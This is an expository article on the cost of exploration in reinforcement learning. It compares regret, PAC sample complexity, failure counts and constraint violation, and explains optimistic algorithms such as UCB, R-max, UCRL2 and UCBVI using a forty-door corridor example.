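# Exploration cost in reinforcement learning: optimism and the number of failures during learning

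## What does exploration cost, and how is it counted?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent or the learner, takes actions in an environment, such as a board game or a factory floor. After each action it receives a number that scores the immediate result, and over time it shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. According to Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, the main difference from supervised learning is that nobody tells the learner which action would have been best, so it finds out how good an action is by taking it.

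Some of the actions a learner takes to explore turn out badly. A game program loses, a walking robot falls over, or a program that assigns treatments gives a patient the worse drug. Researchers have long asked how many such failures a learner needs before it acts well, and how far a designer can reduce that number. Much of the answer depends on optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means choosing actions as if each had the best value still consistent with the data. Researchers measure exploration cost in at least four ways, and a learner that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

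### States, actions and policies

The standard model of a learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the present situation, and an *action* is a choice available to the learner in that state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which a state might be the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient, and an action might be a direction of travel or a choice of medicine. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the *reward* is a number that scores the step. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

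Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which a learner in state 65 has four actions available. It takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It tries action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results because the results depend partly on chance, so trying an action once is often not enough to judge it.

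A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its *value* is the average total reward the learner would get by following it from a given state. When a task has no natural end, theorists usually keep this total finite by shrinking later rewards by a constant factor per step, the discount factor γ. In the many tasks that do end, one attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and the return to the start afterwards is a *reset*. Learning is the search for a policy whose value is close to the highest possible.

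The search involves a choice between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on the data so far, and exploring, which means taking another action to learn about it. The simplest case, called a multi-armed bandit, has a single state and a row of gambling machines with unknown odds. Suppose one machine has paid out on six of ten pulls and another on one of three. With five pulls left, a player should probably stay with the first machine. With five thousand left, three pulls are weak evidence for rejecting the second, and the player would lose little by trying it a few dozen more times compared with what those pulls might reveal. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the longer the game lasts, the worse the consequences of settling too early on an inferior machine.

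### Cheap failures and dear ones

Here, a failure means entering a state that the designer wants the learner to avoid. Whether it matters depends mostly on its consequences, and it matters little if the only consequence is a reset.

Failures do little harm in games, where losing a chess match against a computer uses only a little electricity. The same is true of physical tasks in simulation, where a robot can fall ten thousand times without damage. More recently, developers have trained language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result. A wrong answer earns no reward, and training continues. Chen and colleagues list this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, among those that have improved the models' reasoning.

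Failures matter more when something breaks, someone suffers, or each attempt takes a long time. Chen and colleagues mention that gathering data can be expensive, slow or high-stakes in clinical trials, online advertising and autonomous systems. A robot's fall that matters little in simulation may mean a week of repairs if it happens on a laboratory floor.

Kakade's doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), sorts learning problems by the learner's access to its environment. The strongest access is a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state the designer chooses, so the learner can study a dangerous state without first having to reach it. A weaker form allows resets only to a fixed starting state or distribution of starting states, and the learner must reach other states through its own actions. In the hardest setting there are no resets,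 so the learner has one unbroken chain of experience and, as Kakade puts it, must cope with any "youthful mistakes" it makes.

Engineers often try to move a problem from the hard end of this list to the easy end. Kakade describes work by Bagnell and Schneider on an autonomous helicopter. A human pilot flew it by remote control, the researchers built a model of its dynamics from the flight data, and a program then planned inside the model. The pilot's skill allowed them to collect data in conditions that a learner could not have reached on its own. With this approach, failures can happen in the model instead of on the real helicopter, so long as the model is accurate in the regions that matter. Those tend to include the regions near a crash, where data are hardest to collect.

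### A corridor with forty doors

One small example is enough to compare learners and ways of counting exploration cost. A player walks down a corridor with ten junctions, each with four doors that look alike and never change places. One door leads onward, and the other three kill the player, which ends the episode and sends the player back to the start. Getting through the tenth junction also ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, the only nonzero reward in the corridor.

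This is a tiny MDP with ten junctions, four actions at each, and deterministic transitions. There are 4^10 policies that assign one door to each junction, and exactly one of them gets the player out.

Consider a player that picks a door at random at every junction and guesses afresh on every attempt, with no memory of earlier deaths. It gets past one junction with probability 1/4 and past all ten with probability p = (1/4)^10. Let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The player always uses one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it is then back exactly where it began, so

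N = 1 + (1 − p) N, which gives N = 1/p = 4^10 = 1,048,576.

All but the last of these attempts end in death, so the player dies 1,048,575 times on average. Half of all such players get out within about 727,000 attempts, but one in twenty needs more than 3.1 million. Three quarters of attempts end at the first door, and only one in 262,144 reaches the tenth junction.

If the corridor is a computer game that runs a thousand attempts a second, the average player gets out in under eighteen minutes. If it is a physical course and a robot needs a minute per attempt, the average is two years, so failures take up time even if they never damage the robot. Adding junctions soon makes the search impractical on a computer too. A corridor of twenty junctions needs 4^20 attempts on average, about 1.1 trillion, which would take roughly 35 years at a thousand a second.

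Theorists call this kind of problem a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons, and explains why a common type of learner fails on it. This learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and starts all the estimates at zero. Until it happens on the full correct sequence, every attempt earns zero reward, so every estimate stays at zero and the learner has no reason to prefer one door to another. Kakade's thesis uses a similar chain of states to make the same point about methods that improve a policy by small steps in the direction of more reward. Before the first success, any sensible estimate of that direction is also zero.

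Other versions of the lock use the same arithmetic. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), a lock has A actions and T steps, and the chance of reaching the goal at random after a given first move is 1/A^(T−1). The example in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) has two actions per step and takes 2^N attempts for N steps, so fifty steps would take about 1.1 quadrillion. Researchers still use locks as hard tests. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests its learners on a pair of locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1, and the first action decides which lock the learner enters. A learner that solves the lower-reward lock first may stop exploring before it solves the other.

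The combination lock also shows how problems with many states differ from gambling machines. A crude but popular way to explore is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), this is somewhat wasteful on gambling machines but gives a useful guarantee. On a combination lock, this method's losses grow exponentially with the length of the lock, because a random step achieves nothing unless all the other steps are also right.

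The player takes a million attempts because it forgets which doors killed it. Each death in the corridor shows for certain that one door is deadly, so a player that kept a list would never have to open that door again.

### Regret

The oldest and most widely used measure of what learning costs is *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Write V⋆ for the value of the best policy and Vₖ for the value of the policy that the learner follows in episode k. Over K episodes,

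Regret(K) = Σₖ (V⋆ − Vₖ), summed over k = 1, …, K.

The formula uses each policy's expected value, so a good policy that gets a bad result by chance adds nothing to the sum. Kaelbling and colleagues preferred regret to the alternatives of their time because it counts mistakes whenever they occur. Measuring how soon the learner becomes nearly optimal would favor a learner that gets there quickly through a string of disasters over a slower one that collects more reward on the way.

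In the corridor V⋆ is 1. The random guesser succeeds with probability p in each episode, so each episode adds 1 − p to its regret, and its total regret averages 1,048,575 by the time it first gets out. The regret of a learner that never improves is proportional to K. The regret of a learner that does improve grows more slowly than K, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. For good algorithms in the standard setting, regret grows roughly as the square root of K, so a hundred times as many episodes produce only about ten times as much regret.

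Chen and colleagues explain why low regret also yields a good final policy. If one of the K policies the learner used is picked at random, its average shortfall from the best policy is the expected regret divided by K. By Markov's inequality, the shortfall exceeds 1/δ times this average with probability at most δ. For example, if the expected regret after a million episodes is 10,000, the average shortfall is 0.01, and the chosen policy falls short by no more than 0.1 with probability at least 90%.

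Regret's weakness is that it combines all losses into a single total. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses the example of a program that chooses drug treatments. A few severe complications and many minor side effects can produce the same regret, but a doctor would want to know which had happened.

### Sample complexity of exploration

Kakade's thesis proposes counting the occasions on which the learner falls below a standard. The *sample complexity of exploration* is the number of time steps at which the learner's policy is worse than the best by more than a chosen margin. The margin is the accuracy parameter ε. Let sₜ be the state at time t, and let Vₜ(sₜ) be the reward that the learner can expect from then on, including the effect of whatever it has yet to learn. Time step t counts as a mistake if

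Vₜ(sₜ) < V⋆(sₜ) − ε.

An unlucky learner could exceed any reasonable bound on the number of mistakes, so the bound is allowed to fail with probability at most δ, the confidence parameter. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2018) defines an algorithm's sample complexity as ζ(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm makes at most ζ(ε, δ) mistakes, whatever the MDP and the starting state. The bound may depend on the number of states and actions, the discount factor and the size of the rewards. If it grows only polynomially in these quantities and in 1/ε, the algorithm is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Guessing in the corridor does not qualify, because its exploration cost grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

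*Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) justifies the margin on the grounds that no algorithm can identify the best policy with complete confidence from a finite amount of experience. A learner may need millions of trials to tell apart two doors with average rewards of 0.500 and 0.501, and few designers would care which one it used.

Kakade's bounds on the number of bad steps do not depend on how long the learner runs. The bad steps can come at any time, but all the others are near-optimal. Under this definition, the comparison always starts from the learner's current state. If the learner has fallen into a trap, a state or set of states that it cannot leave, it only has to do as well as is possible from inside the trap.

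For tasks with episodes there is a simpler version, which counts episodes. With Δₖ = V⋆ − Vₖ for the shortfall in episode k, the number of ε-errors is

N(ε) = Σₖ 1{Δₖ > ε},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Regret is the sum of the same Δₖ. One count adds up the sizes of the shortfalls, and the other counts how many of them exceed a threshold.

Dann and colleagues show that a learner with a PAC bound may still fall short of the optimal return by ε/2 in every episode forever. Many PAC algorithms do something like this, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of optimal. Dann and colleagues also show that a learner with the best possible regret bound may make mistakes of any size infinitely often, as long as the mistakes become rare enough.

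They also prove that no algorithm can both keep its expected regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes and guarantee a finite number of ε-errors for small ε, on every problem with two gambling machines. To make only finitely many errors, the learner must eventually stop pulling the machine that looks worse. But that machine may be the better one and have had an unlucky start, in which case the learner never finds out and loses the difference in average payout on every later pull. Keeping expected regret low over an unlimited run therefore requires the learner to never stop exploring entirely, though the errors this causes become steadily rarer.

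Dann and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty with a guarantee they call Uniform-PAC. It bounds N(ε) for every ε at once with probability at least 1 − δ, which implies both convergence to the best policy and low regret with the same probability. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns expected regret. The learner may still get stuck on the wrong machine, but with probability at most δ.

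### The number of failures

Neither count so far mentions failure as such. The most direct measure does nothing else:

Failures(K) = Σₖ 1{the learner enters a failure state in episode k}.

A failure count differs from regret in two ways. It records events that happened, while regret compares averages, and it makes no comparison with the best policy. Suppose a robot walking on ice falls in 1% of its runs even under the best possible policy. If it follows that policy from the start, it has zero regret over 10,000 runs but falls about 100 times. A failure count also leaves out near misses, in which the learner takes a dangerous action without failing. Some researchers therefore count exposure, the number of unsafe actions, whether or not they end in failure.

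In the corridor, any learner's expected regret equals its expected number of deaths, because every episode ends in either escape or death, the best policy never dies, and each death loses the one point that an escape would have earned. For the random guesser, both figures are 1,048,575. The two are no longer equal if a task allows mediocre episodes that end without a failure, or if a death carries a penalty beyond the missed reward.

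In that second case, a designer can keep regret as the measure by attaching a penalty to each death, say 50 points. The penalty is hard to choose, because a value of 50 makes one death count exactly the same as fifty episodes that each lose a point, and there is no way to tell from the mathematics whether that is right.

### Constraint violation

A designer who does not want to assign a penalty to failures can limit them instead. The usual framework is the constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner must maximise reward while keeping the expected cost of an episode at or below a limit α. The cost might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, or the energy used, or the time spent over a speed limit. A learner that does not yet know the environment cannot tell exactly which policies stay within the limit, so it will sometimes exceed it, and the amount by which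 it does so is called the *constraint violation*.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out two ways to add up this amount over K episodes. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy in episode k. The signed sum is

Σₖ (Cₖ − α),

and the sum of positive parts is

Σₖ [Cₖ − α]₊, where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Episodes under the limit can cancel episodes over it in the signed sum, but not in the sum of positive parts. Suppose the limit is 0.1 crashes per episode, and a learner alternates between a policy that never crashes and one that crashes with probability 0.2. Over a hundred episodes, the signed sum is zero, but the sum of positive parts is 5 because fifty episodes exceeded the limit by 0.1 each. A bound on the sum of positive parts implies a bound on the signed sum, but not vice versa.

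Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the popular primal-dual algorithms tend to behave this way. These algorithms penalize cost, raising the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy stays under. As a result, the policy swings back and forth around the limit. Its average over time approaches the best safe policy, but the policy in use at a given time may not. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum for algorithms of this family, and left open whether a stronger bound was possible. Müller and colleagues gave the first proof that it is, for a modified version that damps the swings.

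Regret can cancel in the same way. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best policy that respects it. Its regret for that episode is then negative and can offset losses in other episodes. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that, for a learner that chooses between controllers each round, the losses offset this way are at most a fixed multiple of the positive-part violation. Keeping the positive-part violation small therefore limits both kinds of cancellation.

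Müller and colleagues argue that the signed sum is the wrong measure for safety because driving with excessive care in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the one before. This seems right for most uses, but it depends on who bears the consequences. The expected total number of crashes is αK plus the signed sum, so the alternating learner above has ten expected crashes in a hundred episodes, the same as a learner that stays at the limit throughout. An insurer who pays for crashes across the whole fleet has no reason to prefer one to the other. But a passenger in one of the fifty risky episodes faces twice the permitted risk, which the fifty safe episodes do nothing to reduce.

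Even summing only the positive parts lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones within an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit at every step and adds up the amounts by which single actions exceed it. If the limit is 0.5 per step and two steps cost 0.9 and 0.1, their average equals the limit, but the step-wise violation is 0.4.

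All of these distinctions disappear when a failure has cost 1 and ends the episode, everything else has cost 0, and the limit is zero. No episode can then fall below the limit and offset violations in other episodes, so both sums over episodes equal the expected number of failures.

### Where the counts disagree

Two learners each play 100 episodes of a task in which the best policy loses no points and causes no deaths. Learner A loses 1 point in every episode and never dies. Learner B dies in two episodes, losing 50 points each time, and plays the other 98 perfectly. For simplicity, chance plays no part in this example, and the limit is 0.05 deaths per episode.

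| Count over 100 episodes | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 100 | 100 |
| Episodes more than 0.5 points below the best | 100 | 2 |
| Episodes more than 10 points below the best | 0 | 2 |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 |
| Signed violation | −5 | −3 |
| Sum of positive parts | 0 | 1.9 |

The two learners have equal regret. With a margin of half a point, the number of ε-errors makes learner B look fifty times better, even though only learner B died. With a margin of ten points, the order reverses. Both learners are well within the limit on the signed violation, because learner B's 98 safe episodes more than offset its two deaths. Only counts of deaths or of very bad episodes put learner A clearly ahead. Raising the penalty for a death from 50 points to 500 would make regret favor learner A too, since learner B's regret would rise to 1,000, but this requires someone to decide beforehand how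 heavily to penalize a death.

Which count to use depends on the consequences of a mistake. When only the finished policy matters, as for a learner in a simulator or on verifiable exercises, the natural measure is the number of episodes the learner needs to produce a good policy, and none of the four counts is quite right. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) treats this as a separate problem, best-policy identification. In that setting, the random guesser's million deaths matter only because they use computing time.

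Regret suits tasks in which losses are of one kind and add up, such as advertising, where a system loses a little revenue each time it shows the weaker of two adverts. Kakade's count is more useful when performance within some margin of the best is acceptable, as with a factory controller that has to stay within a few per cent of the best yield. The margin has to reflect a real requirement of the task, because a shortfall just over it and a catastrophe each count as one mistake.

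If every fall means a similar repair for a robot, the number of failures directly measures the owner's repair costs, and assigning points to failures only obscures them. Counting failures makes sense only if the robot can try again. If the first fall would destroy the only robot, the relevant measure is the probability of falling at all.

Constraint violation is a suitable measure when someone has already set a limit, and the way violations are summed should match the kind of limit. A monthly energy budget limits a total, so savings on one day make up for excess on another, and the signed sum is the right measure. A limit on the risk to each patient calls for the sum of positive parts, because lower risk for one patient does not make up for excess risk to another. A limit on the current through a motor applies at every instant and needs the step-wise version, because drawing less current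 later does not repair a burnt-out winding.

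## How does optimism make a learner explore?

A record of past deaths would help the player in the corridor, but the player would still have to decide what to try next. A learner that always takes the action with the best average so far can permanently abandon a good action after an unlucky start. Overrating an action does less lasting harm, because the learner then tries it and the results lower the estimate. Under optimism in the face of uncertainty, the learner therefore gives every action a generous score and takes the action with the highest score.

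### Upper confidence bounds

The simplest version applies to a row of gambling machines with payouts between 0 and 1. After t pulls in total, n of them on a particular machine, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule gives that machine the score

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n).

The second term is the exploration bonus. Suppose that after 104 pulls one machine has averaged 0.5 over 100 tries and another has averaged 0.4 over 4 tries. The first has a bonus of 0.30 and a score of about 0.80. The second has a bonus of 1.52 and a score of about 1.92, so the learner pulls the second. No machine can average 1.92, but the learner uses the scores only to rank the machines. If the second machine went on averaging 0.4, the learner would pull it 54 times in a row before returning to the first.

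The bonus has this form because the average of n noisy payouts typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The logarithm makes a machine's bonus grow slowly while the learner isn't playing it, so the learner eventually tries it again. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985.

The rule also limits how often the learner pulls a bad machine. Suppose a machine gives Δ less reward on average than the best one. Once the learner has pulled it more than 8 ln t / Δ² times, its bonus is below Δ/2. It can then score highest again only if its observed average is unusually far above its true value, or the best machine's is unusually far below. With a gap of 0.1, this comes to about 11,000 pulls in the first million, and a loss of about 1,100 points. A machine with a much smaller gap is harder to rule out, but the learner loses less on each pull.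 Chen and colleagues show that, whatever the gaps are, the expected regret with A machines and T pulls is at most of order √(AT), apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Optimistic starting values and R-max

In an MDP, an action's value depends partly on the states it leads to, and the learner may know little about those either. The crudest remedy is to start every estimate high. In the previous section, the learner that began with zeros had no reason to prefer any door. If it begins with ones, every untried door has the same estimated value as an escape, and each death lowers one entry in the table.

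The starting value should not be higher than necessary. *ReversedQ* tests a learner, RandomizedQ, that starts its estimates at twice the largest total reward still obtainable, because the proof of its regret bound requires the higher value. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the best policy 100%, halving the starting value raised RandomizedQ's score from 9.5% to 47.4% on the pair of combination locks, and from 21.8% to 47.0% on a chain of twenty states. The lock experiment used only twenty runs, with widely varying results, and the chain experiment only five, but both improvements are large.

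Another weakness of optimistic starting values is that they fade as data come in, even if the data aren't good enough to judge the action. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave a version with a guarantee in *R-max*. They note that earlier researchers had used the optimistic bias for years without a theoretical justification, and that Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey listed it among ad hoc techniques.

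R-max keeps a complete model of the environment, most of it fictitious at first:

1. The learner marks every action in every state as unknown. In the model, an unknown action pays the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an invented state that pays Rmax forever.
2. The learner computes the best policy for this model and follows it.
3. It records the reward and the next state each time it takes an action.
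4. When it has enough records of an action, it marks the action as known, replaces the invented entry with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

R-max has no separate setting for exploration. The learner always follows the best policy for its model. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if this policy is unlikely to reach an unknown action, it is nearly optimal in the real environment too, because the model is accurate along its path. Otherwise, the policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown action and adding to the records. This cannot go on forever, because there are only finitely many actions to learn about.

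Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for "enough records" gives about 64 billion tries of each action for an environment with ten states, a planning horizon of ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.1. The number is so large because the formula has to cover environments in which randomness makes small differences hard to detect. Nobody would use that number in practice, and in the corridor one try is enough, because the same door always has the same result.

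### Thirty deaths in the corridor

This example uses R-max with one try per door and a discount factor of 0.9. (Brafman and Tennenholtz maximize average reward instead, but discounting makes the arithmetic easier to follow.) In the model, an untried door gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A door that has killed the player is worth 0. A door that leads to a junction with untried doors is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the imagined reward starts one step later.

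Suppose the third door is the right one at the first junction, and the player tries the doors in order. It dies at the first two doors. On the third attempt it reaches the second junction. Suppose it dies at the door it tries there. Back at the start, the third door is now worth 9 and the untried fourth door is worth 10, so the player opens the fourth door and dies again. It has now tried every door at the first junction, and from then on it always takes the third.

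The same thing happens at every junction. The player opens each of the 30 deadly doors exactly once, so it dies 30 times, all within its first 31 attempts, regardless of luck or the order of the doors. The random guesser dies about a million times. On the physical course, R-max needs about half an hour instead of two years. With twenty junctions, R-max still dies only 60 times.

Some of the thirty deaths happen because the player keeps testing the remaining doors at a junction after finding the way onward. These tests would be unnecessary if the player knew that only one door is safe and that the only reward is at the end of the corridor. Without that information, the next door could give a reward immediately.

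### Why random exploration fails on a chain

A learner that explores at random needs exponentially many attempts on a combination lock even if it remembers everything, so memory alone does not explain R-max's advantage. A small reward near the start can make the delay worse. For example, a learner might face a row of ten states. Moving right takes it to the next state, except in the last state, where moving right earns a reward of 1. Moving left ends the attempt with a reward of 0.01. The learner discounts later rewards and already knows about the small reward but not the large one.

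Suppose a learner takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Moving left looks best, so the learner moves right only by random choice, with probability 0.05 per step. It needs ten moves to the right in a row, which happens about once in 10 trillion attempts. A learner that tossed a coin at every step would succeed once in 1,024 attempts. The first learner is ten billion times slower because it uses what it has learned about the small reward and keeps going back for it.

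An optimistic learner scores each untried move to the right above 0.01, so it reaches the end on its first attempt. In a longer or more complicated chain, it may need to pass through many known states to reach something new, and it plans that route as it would plan one to a known reward. The value of the untried action carries back, step by step, to the start. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) argue for directing exploration towards informative states and actions because random exploration can delay learning exponentially, as Kearns and Singh had described.

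### Confidence sets and bonuses

R-max treats an action as either completely unknown or completely known, which wastes data. After 99 of the 100 tries it requires, the model still contains only the invented entry for that action. Later algorithms reduce the optimism gradually, as the UCB rule does.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) applies optimism to tasks without resets, using an algorithm called UCRL2. The learner estimates the average reward and transition probabilities of every action from its experience so far. It puts a margin around each estimate, which is wide for actions it has rarely tried. Every MDP that fits within all the margins counts as plausible, and with high probability the true one is among them. The learner then finds the plausible MDP and the policy that together give the highest average reward, and follows that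 policy. For example, if an action has led to a good state in three tries out of ten, and the margin allows a probability of up to 0.6, the learner can plan as if the probability were 0.6. It keeps the same policy until the number of times it has taken some action has doubled since it adopted that policy, and then it recomputes everything.

Azar and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), adds a bonus to the values instead. It is for tasks with episodes of a fixed length H. Before each episode the learner works backwards from the last step to the first. For each state and action, it computes

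optimistic value = reward + estimated average of the optimistic value at the next state + bonus,

and caps the result at H, the most that an episode can pay if each step pays at most 1. It then takes the action with the highest optimistic value in each state it visits. The simpler of two bonuses in the paper is 7HL/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state and L is a logarithmic term.

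*A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) shows that the two approaches are closely related. For a broad class of confidence sets, planning in the best plausible MDP gives the same policy as planning in the estimated MDP with a suitable bonus. The shape of the set determines the size of the bonus. This equivalence is useful because confidence sets are easier to reason about and bonuses are easier to compute. Both approaches depend on visit counts, so they need few enough states for the learner to revisit the same ones. Learners that use neural networks need a substitute for these counts.

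### Why the regret stays small

The proof for UCBVI has four steps, and much the same argument works for other optimistic algorithms. Uₖ is the learner's optimistic estimate of what the best policy can earn in episode k. As before, V⋆ is the true value of the best policy and Vₖ is the true value of the policy the learner follows.

**With high probability, the estimate is at least the true optimum in every episode**, or Uₖ ≥ V⋆. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step there is no reward left to earn, so the estimate is correct. If the estimates at one step are at least the true optimal values, so are the estimates at the step before. The learner computes those by averaging the later estimates using its own transition probabilities, which are slightly wrong, and adding a bonus large enough to cover the effect of that error on the true optimal values.

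**Each episode's regret is at most about the sum of the bonuses on its path.** The regret of episode k is V⋆ − Vₖ, which by the first step is at most Uₖ − Vₖ. This difference is easier to handle because both terms describe the policy that the learner actually follows. They differ because Uₖ includes bonuses and uses estimated probabilities. Over the episode, the difference is made up of the bonuses along the path, the effect of the model's errors there, and chance fluctuations that average zero. The errors add roughly another set of bonuses, plus a correction that matters less as data accumulate. Neu and Pike-Burke's version has exactly this form, with an optimistic and a pessimistic margin for each step and one more term for chance.

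The bonus for a state and action shrinks with visits. On the nth visit, it is about cH/√n, where c contains the constants and logarithms.

**Their sum grows slowly.** For a single state and action, 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n. The sum is 18.6 after a hundred visits and 198.5 after ten thousand, so a hundred times as many visits gives less than eleven times the sum. Over K episodes the learner makes KH visits, spread over at most SA pairs, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and then it is at most 2√(SAKH). Multiplying by cH gives

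Regret(K) ≤ 2cH √(SAKH), up to a constant factor and lower-order terms.

In the proof, an episode can have high regret only if the learner's estimate was much too high, which requires large bonuses on the states and actions along its path. Visiting those states and actions shrinks their bonuses, so the learner can be wrong often but cannot keep greatly overestimating the same ones.

Azar and colleagues improve the result with a second bonus, which depends on how much the value of the next state varies. The simple bonus allows for a variance of H² at every step, or H³ over the episode. But an episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so the variances along it can add up to only about H². Accounting for this limit reduces the regret by a factor of √H, to order H√(SAK). They also avoid a factor of √S in the UCRL2 bound by controlling the error in a single number, the value of the next state,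 instead of the error in S probabilities.

### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound limits how badly a particular algorithm can do, while a lower bound is a level of performance that no algorithm can beat in every environment. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. D is the *diameter*, the average number of steps the quickest route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this is longest.

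| | Setting | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | T steps without resets | T^(2/3) at best |
| UCRL2 | T steps without resets | DS√(AT) |
| Lower bound | T steps without resets | √(DSAT) |
| UCBVI | K episodes of H steps | H√(SAK) + H²S²A |
| Lower bound | K episodes of H steps | H√(SAK) |

Jaksch and colleagues derive the R-max entry from the algorithm's sample-complexity bound. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max comes within 2ε of the best return after a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the planning horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. According to Jaksch and colleagues, this number scales with ε as 1/ε³. They prove that UCRL2's average loss per step falls below ε after about D²S²A/ε² steps. The UCBVI entry assumes that SA is at least H.

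The UCRL2 bound is informative only if the diameter D is finite. While exploring, the learner may enter a bad part of the environment, and D limits how long it takes to get back. In a task with episodes, the reset brings the learner back.

Jaksch and colleagues' full regret bound for UCRL2, 34·DS√(AT log(T/δ)), has a large constant. With ten states, four actions, a diameter of ten and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the total reward available until about 1.1 billion steps have passed. The corresponding lower bound has a constant of 0.015. Such bounds show how regret grows, but they don't accurately predict how many failures a particular learner will have.

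Lower bounds come from environments in which the best action is only slightly better than the others. In Chen and colleagues' construction, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and each action there has a chance of about 1/H of removing the learner from that state for the rest of the episode. For the best action, this chance is smaller by an amount of order ε/H². Until a learner has compared the actions for about AH³/(18ε²) rounds, it picks a wrong one with probability at least one third, averaged over the possible positions of the best action. No exploration strategy avoids this, because the difference is too small to detect in fewer rounds.

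This construction lets the transition probabilities differ from one step of the episode to the next. The learner then has H separate models to learn, and the lower bound rises to √(SAH³K). UCBVI matches it too, but only after an initial period called the burn-in. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the burn-in of earlier algorithms. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, and constants and logarithms left out, the formulas give 4 million episodes for UCBVI and 40,000 for the original analysis of a later algorithm, MVP (monotonic value propagation). Algorithms that save memory by not storing a model have longer burn-ins. The burn-in is 40 billion episodes for the one in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and about 10^35 for its predecessor.

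Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in altogether. They prove that a modified MVP has regret of order

min{√(SAH³K), HK}

for every number of episodes, apart from logarithms. The second term is the trivial bound, since a learner cannot lose more than H per episode. MVP is still an optimistic algorithm of the UCBVI type. The main change is that it updates its estimates for an action only when the number of visits reaches a power of two. The difficulty in analyzing UCBVI is that the model and the value estimates come from the same data, so their errors can be linked. Less frequent updates leave far fewer possible histories of visits to consider, which allows a sharper proof.

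This also settles how many episodes the learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best, which is about SAH³/ε². Zhang and colleagues point out that even a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state, does not improve on that order. So in the worst case, a learner that has to reach every state by its own actions needs roughly no more data than one that can start anywhere. This is probably the strongest result in favor of optimism, but it compares only the amount of data, not the consequences of failures, which are harmless in a simulator.

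In their 2026 monograph, Chen and colleagues report that the best algorithm so far without a stored model still has a burn-in that grows as a power of H. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) addresses the same problem for discounted tasks without episodes. In these tasks, the best possible regret over T steps is of order √(SAT/(1 − γ)³), and earlier optimal algorithms had long burn-ins.

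### Unlucky runs

These guarantees concern either the average run or all but a fraction δ of runs. If regret measures crashed robots, the designer may also want to know how bad the remaining runs can be. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) studies the probability that regret exceeds x, for a range of x.

The concern comes from research on gambling machines. Khodadadian and Moharrami cite Fan and Glynn, who showed that when an algorithm is tuned for the lowest possible expected regret, its regret can have a very heavy tail, meaning that disastrous runs are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. One possible cause is an unlucky start, after which a learner with small bonuses may neglect the best machine for a very long time.

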